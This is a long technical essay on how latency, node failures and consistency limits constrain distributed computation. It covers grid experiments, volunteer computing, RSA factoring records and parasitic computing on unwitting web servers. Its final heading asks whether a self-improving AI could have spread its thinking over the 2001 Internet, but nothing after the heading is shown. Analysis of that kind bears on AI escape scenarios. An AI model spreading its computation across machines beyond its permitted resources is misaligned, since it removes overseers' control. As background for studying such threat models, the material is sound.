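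For the Internet, Sandberg assumed a length of a million meters and signals close to the speed of light, and put S at "around 3", or "slightly higher than the human mind". The paper does not state the cycle time. Light takes 3.3 milliseconds to travel a million meters, so an S of 3 implies a cycle of about one millisecond, which is similar to a neuron's but far longer than that of any computer on the Internet. Sandberg also mentions intercontinental delays of hundreds of milliseconds, which would make S a few hundred even with a one-millisecond cycle.

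Sandberg gives no figure for a cluster, but it is easy to calculate one from a typical latency of 10 microseconds.

| System | Delay | S with a cycle of 1 millisecond | S with a 3 GHz clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 1 millisecond | 1 | (no such clock) |
| Cluster in a data center | 10 microseconds | 0.01 | 30,000 |
| Internet, with Sandberg's length and speed | 3.3 milliseconds | 3 | 10 million |
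| Internet, far side of the Earth through fiber | 100 milliseconds | 100 | 300 million |

The millisecond column is relevant to whether a widely spread system could keep up with the pace of a brain, and the 3 GHz column to how long a processor sits idle when it needs a number from far away. A large S does no harm to a program that rarely needs such a number, like the search for an encryption key.

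Sandberg's later essay, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, puts the brain's S between 0.1 and 10, because delays within the brain range from a few milliseconds to 100. A chip's S is about 0.3, much higher than in the 1999 paper. Sandberg also explains that a system with a large S is still possible, because its parts can form groups that stay in step internally and communicate with one another more slowly. In the 1999 paper, he argues that the brain already works this way, with fast low-level systems doing most of the processing and slower high-level ones stepping in when necessary. He estimates that a humanlike mind in software, running at normal human speed, could span at most 30,000 kilometers before delays slowed it down, assuming signals travel at the full speed of light. In glass fiber, where light travels at two-thirds of that speed, the limit would be about 20,000 kilometers,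 just enough to reach the far side of the Earth.

### Shared data and failing nodes

Everything so far assumes that the nodes keep working. If each node fails on average once every 1,000 days, a cluster of 1,000 nodes has about one failure a day. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a set of models for planning machine-learning systems, assumes that failures are independent and that a node's age doesn't affect its chance of failing. On those assumptions, the cluster has a 37% chance of getting through one day without a failure and a 0.005% chance of getting through ten.

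A program can survive the loss of a node if other nodes have copies of its data, but then the copies have to match. Suppose a user in Tokyo changes a shared value, and a moment later a user in London reads it from a nearby node. That node can return the new value only if it has received the update from Tokyo, so it must either wait for a message or risk returning an outdated value.

In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that a web service cannot guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved a precise version in 2002, now known as the CAP theorem. Its terms have narrow meanings:

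- Atomic consistency means that all reads and writes look as if they happened one at a time, each at a single instant. A read that starts after a write has finished must return the value from that write or from a later one.
- Availability means that every request to a working node eventually gets a response.
- Partition tolerance means that the guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages between nodes.

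The theorem concerns an asynchronous network, where nodes have no clocks and can act only on their own computations and the messages they receive. In such a network, no algorithm for a value that nodes can read and write can guarantee both availability and atomic consistency in all fair executions, including those with lost messages. (An execution is fair if every part of the system that can act keeps getting its turn.)

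Gilbert and Lynch prove this by dividing the nodes into two groups and letting the network lose every message between them. A user writes a new value in the first group. Availability requires this write to finish, even though no message about it can reach the second group. Another user then reads the value from the second group, and availability requires that group to respond. It can only return the old value, which violates atomic consistency.

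When messages can be lost, the impossibility remains even if nodes have clocks and delivery times have a known limit. But nodes can then compromise: a node can wait as long as a reply could take, conclude that a message has been lost, and only then return a value that may be outdated. Without clocks it can't do this, because it can't tell a lost message from a slow one.

The theorem forces a choice between consistency and availability only when the network fails. In *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, Kleppmann therefore considers it misleading to summarize the theorem as a choice of any two of the three properties, because a partition is a network fault, not a feature a designer can select. He also points out that the theorem sets no time limit on availability. A node that answers after a week counts as available, so if every partition eventually ended, an algorithm could wait for the network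 to recover. The impossibility result therefore depends on partitions that can last forever.

For a real system, it is more useful to ask how long an operation must wait, and Kleppmann collects earlier results on this. Under atomic consistency, both reads and writes must take longer as the network delay grows. Sequential consistency only requires all nodes to see the operations in one common order, possibly late, and it allows either reads or writes, but not both, to finish without waiting. Under causal consistency, which ensures that no node sees an effect before its cause, neither has to wait. The length of the wait also depends on the algorithm. Some need replies from only a majority of the copies, so a few distant or disconnected nodes do not delay them.

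Getting nodes to agree on a decision, such as the order of a series of updates, is harder still. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no algorithm can guarantee agreement in an asynchronous network if even one node may crash (Gilbert and Lynch, *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*). If messages always arrive within a known time, nodes can reach agreement, but tolerating f crashes takes f + 1 rounds of messages. Tolerating ten crashes therefore takes 11 rounds, or at least 1.1 seconds if each round takes 100 milliseconds. Most practical systems rely on the network eventually delivering messages promptly for long enough to reach agreement, which is then possible as long as fewer than half the nodes crash.

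### Which limits apply to every program?

The speed of light delays a program only when a step needs a result from a distant node. The longest chain of such steps sets a minimum running time. If each of 1,000 successive rounds needs data from the far side of the Earth, the program spends at least 100 seconds waiting for light to travel through glass fiber, however fast its processors are. The search for an encryption key waits only a fifth of a second over the same distance, because it needs just one round trip.

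Amdahl's formula also holds for every program whose work divides into a serial part and a perfectly parallel one. The serial share depends on the algorithm and the problem size, and a different algorithm may have a smaller one. The best numbers of nodes in the worked example are even more specific, because they changed when the nodes exchanged data in a different pattern. Overhead and the gap depend on the equipment and its software.

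The CAP theorem limits every algorithm that guarantees atomic consistency, but many programs don't need it. Gilbert and Lynch give the example of a service that returns π to 100 decimal places. Its servers never have to coordinate, because the right answer never changes. A program that searches for keys also doesn't need a single up-to-date record of which ranges are finished. If two nodes search the same range, they waste some time, but the result is still correct.

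On a slow network, the most helpful change is often to exchange data less frequently. Combining the example's 1,000 rounds into 10 would increase its speedup as much as making the problem 100 times larger. Some programs, such as the weather forecast, can't do this without changing their results. Others improve a rough answer step by step and can tolerate somewhat outdated data, although they may then need more steps to reach the same accuracy.

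## What happened when clusters in different cities ran one program?

In the 1990s several groups wanted to combine computers across whole countries. The Legion project at the University of Virginia called its goal a "worldwide virtual computer". Users would start a program without choosing a machine or copying files to it, and the system would find free computers at any participating site. Researchers called such a system a metacomputer, and later a grid. It would clearly be useful for running many separate jobs, but it was much less certain whether a single program whose parts exchanged frequent messages could run faster on several sites than on one.

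### The I-WAY experiment

I-WAY, a year-long experiment in 1995, linked supercomputers, data stores and virtual reality displays at 17 sites in North America. According to *Overview of the I-WAY* (DeFanti, Foster and colleagues, 1996), the project began in April, and by December more than 60 applications were running at a conference in San Diego. The organizers connected about a dozen existing research networks, most of which had links of at least 155 Mbit/s, nearly eight times the bandwidth shared by all 16 nodes of the first Beowulf.

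In *Software Infrastructure for the I-WAY High-Performance Distributed Computing Experiment*, Foster, Geisler and colleagues describe how the sites worked together. Each site installed the same type of workstation, running the same software. A user could log in to any of these workstations and use computers at every site where they had an account. A central scheduler allocated computing time, and the workstations passed its requests to the local machines.

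Many of the difficulties were administrative. Users needed a separate account at every site, and most found it annoying to copy files between sites. Many local schedulers couldn't reserve processors for a particular time, so some sites set processors aside for I-WAY, and these often sat idle.

Most applications ran successfully "at least some of the time", and the network was less reliable than the software. In many of the demonstrations, a scientist stood in a room with 3D images projected on its walls and interacted with a simulation running on a distant supercomputer. Other groups divided one computation among several supercomputers, but neither paper reports how much faster this made it. DeFanti and colleagues left the study of performance limits to future research. Some of the organizers later started Globus, a project to develop software for finding computers at other sites, managing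 trust between institutions and sharing files.

### Four clusters and eight programs

In 1997 Bal and colleagues made the missing measurements on their Distributed ASCI Supercomputer (DAS), which consisted of clusters at four Dutch universities. All the nodes were identical PCs, so only the network could make four clusters slower than one.

| | Within a cluster | Between clusters | Ordinary Internet on a quiet Sunday morning |
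|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip for a short message | 40 microseconds | 2.7 milliseconds | 8 milliseconds |
| Bandwidth | 208 Mbit/s | 4.53 Mbit/s | 1.8 Mbit/s |

Only two of the four clusters were running at the time, so the researchers imitated four by dividing the 64-node Amsterdam cluster into four groups of 15 nodes, each group with a gateway computer. They slowed the links between the groups to match the real line from Amsterdam to Delft. To check the imitation, they ran every program on both the real pair of clusters and an imitation pair. The running times differed by 1.14% on average.

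The eight programs came from different fields, and their programmers had designed them for a single fast machine. The researchers kept the problem sizes fixed, although larger problems would have made the slow links matter less. They compared four clusters of 15 nodes with a single cluster of 15, because adding remote machines is pointless if they slow a program down. The second comparison was with a single cluster of 60 nodes, which was the best result they could expect.

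Five of the unmodified programs ran faster on four clusters than on one, but only two came close to the speed of 60 nodes in one place. One generates test patterns for electronic circuits, and the other solves sliding-tile puzzles. Both divide their work well and seldom need to communicate between clusters.

### Sending less over the slow links

A simulation of water molecules slowed down badly when it ran across several clusters. In each round, every processor needed the positions of the molecules on half of the other processors, so up to 15 processors in a cluster fetched the same data over the same slow link. The researchers assigned one processor in each cluster to handle the data from a given remote processor. This processor fetched the data once, kept a copy and sent it to its neighbors on request. At the end of the round, it also added up the forces that its neighbors had calculated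 and sent only the sum. Requests between clusters fell from 25,665 to 4,609, and the program ran almost as fast as on a single 60-node cluster.

The program that looked for the shortest route through 17 cities kept a queue of partial routes on one processor, and every other processor fetched its jobs from there. With four clusters, about 75% of the jobs had to cross a slow link. The researchers divided the jobs among the clusters in advance and gave each cluster its own queue, which cut the requests between clusters from 12,221 to 111. A cluster with easy jobs could now run out of work before the others, but the program still became much faster.

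A third program calculated the shortest path between every pair of points in a network of 3,000 points. In each of its 3,000 rounds, one processor had to send a row of a table to all the others before they could start. This broadcast took 65 microseconds within a cluster and 3 milliseconds across clusters, so the broadcasts alone could add about 9 seconds.

Part of the delay came from the programming system, which delivered broadcasts to all processors in the same order. A sender had to wait for a sequence number, and the messages that settled the order usually crossed the slow links too. Each processor sent all its rows before the next one began, so the researchers used a single sequencer, the program that hands out the numbers, and moved it to whichever cluster was sending. The sender then got its numbers quickly and could continue while its earlier rows were still on their way.

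### Skipping exchanges in a grid solver

The fourth program to improve substantially, SOR (successive overrelaxation), solves equations on a grid. It can find, for example, the steady temperature at every point of a metal plate whose edges have fixed temperatures. It starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts each value according to the values around it, stopping when a pass over the grid changes the values by less than a chosen amount. The test grid had 3,500 rows of 900 values, and the program needed 52 passes.

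Each processor had a block of rows and exchanged its edge rows with two neighbors at the start of every pass. Most neighbors were in the same cluster, so only the processors at either end of a cluster used a slow link. On four 16-node clusters, the exchange over that link took 5 milliseconds of a pass that lasted about 100. The delay was small, but it spread through the cluster because each processor had to wait for rows from a neighbor that was already late. The original program ran no faster on four 15-node clusters than on one.

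The researchers first tried to hide the delay. Each processor sent its edge rows, worked on its inner rows while the messages traveled, and did the edge rows last. This brought a modest improvement.

They then skipped two out of every three exchanges between clusters but kept all the exchanges inside each cluster. As a result, a processor at the edge of a cluster often worked with an outdated copy of its neighbor's row. The program needed about 55 to 57 passes instead of 52, an increase of 5–10%, but the number of exchanges across each boundary fell from 52 to about 19. Four clusters were now faster than one, and nearly as fast as 60 nodes in a single cluster.

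The program can use outdated rows because it repeats its calculation until the values stop changing. An outdated row slows this process but usually doesn't change the final values. Earlier mathematical work had shown that the method still converges in most cases even if processors exchange rows at random. A weather forecast can't use outdated data this way because it has no such final state.

Skipping exchanges only helps up to a point. With more clusters, a larger share of exchanges crosses a slow link, so the program skips more of them. Changes then take longer to spread through the grid, and the program needs more passes. Engineers who train neural networks over slow connections make a similar trade, accepting less progress per step in return for fewer exchanges.

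### Why Awari failed, and what changed

After the repairs, seven of the eight programs ran faster on four clusters than on one. The exception analyzed Awari, an African board game in which players move stones between pits. The program uses retrograde analysis, which starts from final positions with a known result and works backward to evaluate earlier ones. It spreads the positions over all the processors, and whenever it settles the value of one, it has to update others, which could be on any processor.

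On a single 64-node cluster, the program sent about 240,000 messages per second, averaging only 35 bytes each. On four 15-node clusters, with 60 processors in total, it took longer than on one processor.

The researchers had one machine in each cluster collect the outgoing messages and send those for the same remote cluster together. Requests between clusters fell from 1.3 million to about 39,000, but the amount of data fell by only about half. The program ran twice as fast as before, but four clusters were still slower than one. Because the updates went to unpredictable places, there was no repeated data to store locally and no obvious way to keep the traffic within a cluster.

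By 2008 the Dutch universities had a new machine, DAS-3, with private optical links. In *Experiences with Fine-grained Distributed Supercomputing on a 10G Testbed*, Verstoep, Maassen and colleagues ran Awari on three of DAS-3's clusters, using 24 nodes and 48 processor cores in each. A round trip between clusters took 1.3 to 2.6 milliseconds, not much less than in 1997. But each pair of clusters had about 5 Gbit/s available over the shared 10 Gbit/s links, more than a thousand times as much as before.

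Awari benefits from bandwidth even when latency is high because its processors rarely wait for answers. When a processor needs the value of a position stored on another processor, it sends that processor a description of the job and works on other positions in the meantime. The other processor finishes the job or passes it on. For the largest problem, the processors exchanged 14.8 billion messages averaging 2 kilobytes each.

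More bandwidth alone wasn't enough. On the larger problems, the program at first took 2.1 times as long on three clusters as on a single cluster with the same number of processors and the same communication protocol. It lost most of the extra time in phases when it sent little data. To check whether a phase was over, the program passed a message around a ring of all the processors, which was quick within one cluster but slow between cities. The processors also waited for this message before they sent half-full batches of updates.

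The team replaced the ring with a tree and let each processor send its remaining batches on its own schedule. In a test on a medium-sized problem, these two changes accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement. Another 15% came from giving each destination its own queue, so a slow transfer to another city no longer held up messages to a processor nearby. The rest came from larger batches and from checking less often for new messages. A check that found nothing took 61 microseconds with TCP, the standard Internet protocol, and 2 microseconds with the cluster's own protocol.

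With all the changes, the program was mostly within 15% of the speed of a single cluster. That comparison somewhat understates the slowdown, because both sides used TCP, which a single cluster doesn't need. In the original version, a single cluster took about 70% longer with TCP than with its own protocol.

The team also connected the clusters over the public Internet, using their universities' ordinary 1 Gbit/s links. The original program ran more than 300% slower over the Internet than on the private networks. The researchers tried only smaller problems, to avoid congesting connections that other people were using.

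### How large a gap can programs tolerate?

In *Sensitivity of Parallel Applications to Large Differences* (1999), Plaat, Bal and colleagues studied how the gap between fast and slow links affects six programs. They started from large parallel computers of the time, in which the slowest link was usually less than ten times slower than the fastest, and widened the gap until it matched typical long-distance networks. Programs designed for uniform links slowed down considerably once the gap was larger than in existing machines. After the researchers rearranged the messages so that most stayed on fast links, four of the six programs tolerated a gap at least ten times as large without a severe loss of speedup.

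The changes were fairly simple, but in the 1997 study each one helped only a single program, and someone had to understand that program well enough to rewrite it. The Amsterdam group therefore tried to build such changes into general software. *Programming Environments for High-Performance Grid Computing* (Kielmann, Bal and colleagues, 2001) describes MagPIe, a library that replaces MPI's group operations, such as broadcasts and sums. It sends each piece of data to a cluster at most once, and no message crosses more than one slow link. Programmers can use it without changing their code.

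Another of the group's systems, Satin, divides a problem into smaller and smaller jobs and lets idle processors take jobs from busy ones. If an idle processor picks another processor at random from four equal clusters, about 75% of its requests go to a different cluster, and it has to wait for each reply. In Satin's improved method, the idle processor sends one request to a remote cluster and keeps requesting work from other processors in its own cluster until the reply arrives. In tests with artificially slowed links, many with a latency of 100 milliseconds, programs ran almost as fast this way as on one large cluster.

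Kielmann and colleagues concluded that most programs could be rewritten for slow links, except those that inherently need high bandwidth between clusters and those that have to synchronize often. Awari was in the first group, and faster links later solved much of its problem. More bandwidth doesn't help the second group, because those programs have to stop and wait many times per second.

### From Amsterdam to Tokyo

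Longer distances require a larger grain size. *MPICH-G2*, which describes a version of MPI for computers at several sites, mentions a program that ran across four supercomputers in California and Illinois. The program reached a scaling efficiency of 88% on 1,140 processors and 63% on 1,500, with a problem five times larger than in any previous run.

The CosmoGrid project, which began in 2007, connected supercomputers in Amsterdam, Edinburgh, Espoo in Finland, and Tokyo to simulate how gravity shapes the distribution of dark matter. Groen, Portegies Zwart and colleagues (2011) explain in *High Performance Gravitational N-body Simulations on a Planet-wide Distributed Supercomputer* that the program cut the simulated universe into slices, one for each site. Each site exchanged particles only with the sites holding neighboring slices, and the program moved the boundaries so that all sites took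 equally long to calculate the forces.

A round trip between the Netherlands and Japan took about 0.27 seconds, more than 3,000 times as long as one within a supercomputer. By the team's formula, a run on s sites needs 5s + 3 successive exchanges per time step, each taking one round trip. Two sites need 13 exchanges, or 3.5 seconds of latency, and four sites need 23, or 6.2 seconds. The full simulation, with 8.6 billion particles, needed about 100 seconds of work per step, so the latency added little. In a test with only 17 million particles, each step took 15.5 seconds across Amsterdam and Tokyo, including 3.7 seconds of communication, compared with 11.8 seconds on the same number of processors in Amsterdam alone.

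*Simulating the universe on an intercontinental grid of supercomputers* (2010) reports an efficiency of 90% for Amsterdam and Tokyo, and Groen and colleagues report about 87% despite some 30,000 kilometers of cable. The public Internet was also usable for this program, though not for Awari. Groen and colleagues ran it on five Dutch clusters over regular Internet connections between universities. With 60 processors in total and the smaller of two problems, a step took 13.6 seconds in one cluster and 16.2 seconds in five. With 120 processors and eight times as many particles, it took 62.8 seconds in one cluster and 98.7 in five, partly because the work was unevenly divided.

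The bandwidth of the long-distance links depended heavily on their settings. A single stream of data from Amsterdam to Tokyo reached only 10 megabytes per second, but 64 parallel streams together reached about 100. The direct connection between Edinburgh and Espoo worked so poorly that sending the data through Amsterdam was faster. In one test, this detour cut communication time from 13.2 to 4.8 seconds per step.

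Groen and Portegies Zwart (2015), in *From Thread to Transcontinental Computer*, later described how much time and effort the project had taken. More than a dozen organizations controlled parts of the network, and the team failed to get them to use the same settings. In Tokyo, someone had to dig a hole and lay a cable between two buildings. Amdahl's law also limited the program's speed. One serial part had taken less than 1% of the time on small problems, but it grew so much on larger ones that the team had to rewrite it to run in parallel.

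The hardest part was getting all the supercomputers at the same time. The center in Amsterdam accepted reservations by phone. In Finland, a reservation locked other users out, so the team asked for one only as a last resort. In Edinburgh, the best method was to submit a very large job just before scheduled maintenance, so that it would start when the machine came back, and schedule the other sites for that time. The machine in Tokyo was too busy for any reservations. The team ran small tests on all four machines, but its large runs used either the three European machines or the ones in Amsterdam and Tokyo.

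Groen and Portegies Zwart reported an efficiency of up to 93%, so the distance between the machines was not the main obstacle. They still doubted that anyone would link the world's largest supercomputers this way, because joining two at best doubles the speed of one. They thought it more feasible to connect 10 to 100 smaller clusters, whose owners are usually more flexible about who uses them and when. After CosmoGrid, their group shifted toward making its programs faster on single machines.

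## What has the public Internet been able to compute?

The CosmoGrid team struggled to reserve four supercomputers for the same hour. Volunteer computing projects, which recruit home computers over the public Internet, can't reserve machines. Owners switch their computers off without warning, and some computers return wrong results. Volunteer computing works because no computer has to wait for another.

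### Work units and duplicates

The project's server cuts a large job into units. Each volunteer installs a program that runs while the computer is otherwise idle. The program downloads a unit, works on it for hours or days, uploads the result and requests another unit. If no result arrives by the deadline, the server sends the unit to someone else. The volunteers' computers never contact one another.

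SETI@home, which the University of California, Berkeley ran from 1999 to 2020, searched radio telescope recordings for signals from other civilizations. Each unit of work covered 107 seconds of a narrow band of frequencies and was about 350 kilobytes. A 56 kbit/s modem could download it in about a minute, and a typical PC needed about a day to process it. By the summer of 2001 the project had enlisted 2.9 million computers. Over the following year it averaged about 27 teraflops (trillion operations per second), while the fastest supercomputer at the end of 2001 reached 7.2 on the Linpack test. In 2013 SETI@home's capacity was about 670 teraflops.

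The server has to check the results it receives, because faulty processors make mistakes and a few SETI@home volunteers faked results to climb the project's public rankings. It usually sends each unit to two volunteers and accepts the result only if their answers match. If they don't, it sends out a third copy. If the owners of 1% of the computers conspire to return the same false answer, and the server assigns units at random, they receive both copies of only about one unit in 10,000. This checking reduces the project's throughput by at least half.

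The server can check some answers without having a second volunteer repeat the work. If a volunteer reports the key to an encrypted message, the server can try the key at once. But if a volunteer reports that the key isn't in a given range, the server can usually check this only by having someone search the range again.

The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, which looks for primes that are one less than a power of 2, also rechecks its discoveries. In October 2024 a participant using thousands of GPUs in 17 countries found the largest known prime, which has more than 41 million digits. According to PC Gamer's *A former Nvidia employee discovered the world's largest known prime number*, a GPU in Dublin identified the candidate, and further tests on different hardware confirmed it. Testing a number this size takes about 136 million squarings, each starting from the result of the one before,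 so the other GPUs couldn't speed up the test, though they could test other numbers in the meantime.

### RSA-129

Factoring a large number takes both a search that suits volunteers and a calculation that doesn't. RSA, an encryption method from 1977, relies on a number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. Its inventors offered $100 for decoding a message protected by a 129-digit number, now known as RSA-129. One of them estimated that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years.

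Atkins, Graff and colleagues, in *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, describe how they factored it in 1994 with a method called the quadratic sieve. The idea is to find two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the number in question. A small example is 1,649:

- 41² leaves a remainder of 32, and 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80².
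- 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder.
- 1,649 therefore divides 114² − 80², which equals (114 − 80) × (114 + 80), or 34 × 194.
- The largest number that divides both 34 and 1,649 is 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

The product of the two remainders is a square because 32 is 2⁵ and 200 is 2³ × 5², so each prime appears an even number of times. For a large number, the first stage, sieving, collects a great many squares, each called a relation, whose remainders break down into small primes, apart from one or two larger ones. The second stage, the matrix step, looks for a set of relations in which every prime appears an even number of times.

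Relations are independent of one another, so anyone can look for them anywhere. About 600 volunteers with more than 1,600 machines found about 80% of them, and several massively parallel MasPar computers found the rest. The volunteers mostly ran the search program at night and on weekends. It needed 10.5 megabytes of memory, too much for many computers of the time, so the organizers also wrote a version that needed 6.5 megabytes but ran at less than half the speed. One company ran the program on a couple of fax machines.

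Sieving took just under 220 days and produced 8.4 million relations. The server could check each relation by testing whether its equation held, so no one had to repeat the work to verify it. About one relation in 10,000 was unacceptable, often because an e-mail system had damaged it. A volunteer could overlook a relation without harm, because any other relation would do.

The volunteers' machines each sent an average of about 20 relations a day. At the organizers' estimate of 350 bytes per relation, that is 7 kilobytes a day, which even a very slow connection could handle.

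The matrix step began with a table of 569,466 rows and 524,339 columns. Each row stood for a relation or a combination of relations, and nearly every column stood for a prime. An entry in a prime's column showed whether that prime appeared an odd or even number of times. A workstation condensed the table to about 188,000 rows and 188,000 columns, which took up 4.4 gigabytes.

A computer can solve such a table by elimination. It picks a row with an odd entry in some column and adds that row to every other row with an odd entry there, which makes those entries even. It then moves on to another column. Each of the about 188,000 rounds starts from the table the previous round left. A MasPar MP-1, a single machine with 16,384 small processors, took 45 hours to do this. One wrong bit could have made the whole calculation worthless, so the researchers planted 268 known solutions in the table, and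 all of them turned up at the regular intervals expected.

If the researchers had divided the table among the volunteers' machines, every machine would have had to receive the chosen row in every round. Each machine would have received about 2.2 gigabytes in total, as much as it would have sent in 860 years of sieving. Part of the table would also have become unavailable whenever a volunteer switched off a computer.

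The MasPar found 205 real solutions, each with a one in two chance of revealing the factors. The first three failed, and the fourth worked on April 2, 1994.

Atkins and his co-authors estimated that a single Sparc 10 workstation would have taken about 120 years. They also calculated that all the machines on the Internet in October 1994, at least 3 million, could in principle have done the job in three hours. But that figure leaves out the matrix step, which took 45 hours and couldn't be shared among volunteers. By Amdahl's law, that step limits the speedup over the workstation to a factor of about 23,000, however many people take part.

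### The records of 2026

Later factoring records relied less on the public and used the number field sieve, which finds relations differently but also ends with a matrix step. In 2020 a French and American team factored RSA-250, an 829-bit number. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) reports that this took 2,700 years of processor-core time on tens of thousands of machines belonging to research groups, universities and national computing centers.

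By then, several clusters could share the matrix step. The block Wiedemann method, which can replace elimination, repeatedly multiplies a block of vectors by the matrix. Each cluster can run a separate chain of multiplications, and one computer combines the results at the end. Clusters in France, Japan and Switzerland shared the matrix step for RSA-768 this way in 2009. Within each chain, however, every multiplication needs the result of the previous one, so each chain still needs a cluster with a fast network.

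In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit number RSA-260. An INRIA researcher who had worked on RSA-250 expected factoring it to take about three times as much computing as RSA-250, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*. Lu used open-source software, and Cognition's AI coding agent, Devin, helped adapt it to GPUs, tune its settings and organize the runs. Lu said the work ran on spare GPU capacity.

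Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* gives the breakdown:

| Stage | GPU-days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation (choosing the polynomials) | 643 | 13% |
| Sieving | 3,813 | 77% |
| Matrix step | 467 | 9% |

The matrix had 656 million rows and 98.4 billion nonzero entries. Lu moved this step to GPUs as well. The whole computation took about two weeks, so at least 33 GPUs must have worked on the matrix at the same time.

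Home computers would have struggled with a matrix of this size. In a chain that handles 64 vectors at once, it needs at least 10 million multiplications, each producing a 5.2-gigabyte result. If a node had to upload just 1% of each result at 40 Mbit/s, the uploads would take more than three years.

Sixteen days after Lu's record, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit number RSA-896. His announcement, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), credits Anthropic's AI model Claude as a partner in the work. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes the hardware as idle GPUs, and *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) puts their number at up to 2,048. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) reports that the record still stood on December 1 and attributes it to the number field sieve on GPUs and better engineering, with no mathematical breakthrough.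 Because the method was still the number field sieve, it still required a matrix step.

These records were set on idle machines, like the volunteers' computers in 1994, but the machines were data-center GPUs controlled by one organization. Such an organization can sieve on scattered spare machines and then reserve a well-connected group for the matrix.

The older method, the quadratic sieve, has also benefited from GPUs. In July 2026 a GPU program from Paderborn University used it to factor RSA-155, a 512-bit number, although Atkins and his colleagues had suspected that RSA-129 would be the method's last big factorization. Paderborn's *cuda-mpqs* reports that sieving accounts for 77% to 91% of the running time for a 100-digit number, which takes less than a minute to factor on a data-center GPU.

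### Using web servers without permission

Atkins and his colleagues thought they could recruit 100,000 machines without "superhuman or unethical efforts", which for them ruled out releasing a worm or virus. In 2001 researchers at the University of Notre Dame found a way to make other people's computers work for them without breaking in, which they named parasitic computing. Freeh, one of the researchers, points out in *Computing with the TCP checksum* that computers already do a lot of computation just to send and receive messages. The researchers used one of these calculations to test answers to a logic problem.

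The Internet protocol TCP protects each message with a checksum. The sender splits the message into 16-bit numbers, adds them up, flips every bit of the sum and puts the result in the header. The receiver adds up the numbers and the header value. If the total isn't sixteen ones, the message has changed on the way, and the receiver drops it without replying.

The logic problem had 16 true-or-false variables in eight pairs. In some pairs exactly one variable had to be true, and in the others both did. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the first kind of pair had to add up to 1 and the second to 2. The researchers therefore knew the correct sums without knowing a solution. They put the matching checksum in each message's header and a possible solution in the body.

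A web server dropped any message that carried a wrong solution, because the checksum didn't match. A message with a right solution passed the check and reached the web software, which couldn't parse it as a request and sent back an error message, so any reply meant that the solution was correct. The experiment used servers in North America, Europe and Asia without their owners' knowledge.

The sending computer could have tested the solutions faster itself. With 16 variables there are 65,536 possible solutions, and each one required a separate message. Sending and receiving a message took hundreds of processor cycles, while the server performed only a few additions and one comparison. Missing replies were also ambiguous, because a lost message looked the same as a wrong solution. In tests with a correct solution, the failure rate ranged from about 1 in 100 to less than 1 in 17,000.

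The researchers presented the experiment as a proof of concept and suggested that a different protocol might allow larger calculations per message. The sender benefits only when doing the calculation itself would take more work than sending the message. A web server does only the calculations its protocols require, whereas a volunteer's computer in the RSA-129 project did more than an hour of work for each 350-byte relation because its owner had agreed to install a program written for that purpose.

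### How Folding@home divided a serial simulation

Folding@home, which started at Stanford University in 2000, uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins fold into their working shapes. The program calculates the forces on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny distance and repeats. A typical step covers 2 femtoseconds (2 millionths of a nanosecond), so simulating one millisecond takes 500 billion steps. These steps are hard to divide among computers because each one needs the positions from the step before.

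The project ran many short simulations instead of one long one. Suppose a protein takes 10 microseconds to fold on average and is equally likely to fold at any moment. If 10,000 computers each simulate 30 nanoseconds, they cover 300 microseconds in total, and the protein should fold in about 30 of the runs. Researchers can estimate the folding rate to within about 18% from those 30 runs, although no computer has simulated close to 10 microseconds.

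This simple version fails if the protein has to pass through several intermediate shapes, because a short run rarely gets through all of them. In that case, researchers build a Markov state model, which doesn't need any single run to include the whole process. They sort the shapes into groups, or states, and use the short runs to count how often the protein moves from one state to another in a fixed time. For example, one in 1,000 runs that start in the unfolded state might reach an intermediate state within 10 nanoseconds, and one in 1,000 that start in the intermediate state might fold completely in the same time. If the protein never moves backward, each stage takes 10 microseconds on average, so folding takes 20.

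The server can also start new runs from states that earlier runs rarely visited. To make a simulation longer, the server takes the final positions of the atoms from one volunteer's computer and sends them to another volunteer's computer, which continues from there. The second computer can't start until the first has finished.

In April 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic brought in many new volunteers, Folding@home reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer on the TOP500 at the time managed about a sixteenth of that on Linpack. The comparison flatters Folding@home, whose figure converts the work of GPUs into the larger number of operations that ordinary PC processors would need for it. Still, no single machine offered comparable throughput for independent tasks. (Volunteers have also trained neural networks together, which requires much more communication.)

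The statistical method has limits. It assumes that a protein's next move depends only on its present state, not on how it got there, which is true only if the researchers have chosen the states well. If none of the short runs reaches an important shape, the model omits that shape. The model also gives the probabilities of many possible histories, whereas some researchers want to follow one protein continuously, partly to check such models.

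Folding@home could run hundreds of thousands of simulations at once, but it could advance each one only as fast as a single volunteer's computer allowed, so a long simulation needed a faster machine. In 2010 D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory, reported a simulation that covered about a millisecond of a small protein's motion. It ran on Anton, a supercomputer with 512 nodes of custom-built chips and a very fast network. If home computers had divided the atoms among themselves and exchanged positions once per step, with a latency of 35 milliseconds, they would have spent about 550 years waiting for messages.

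## Could a self-improving AI have spread its thinking over the Internet of 2001?

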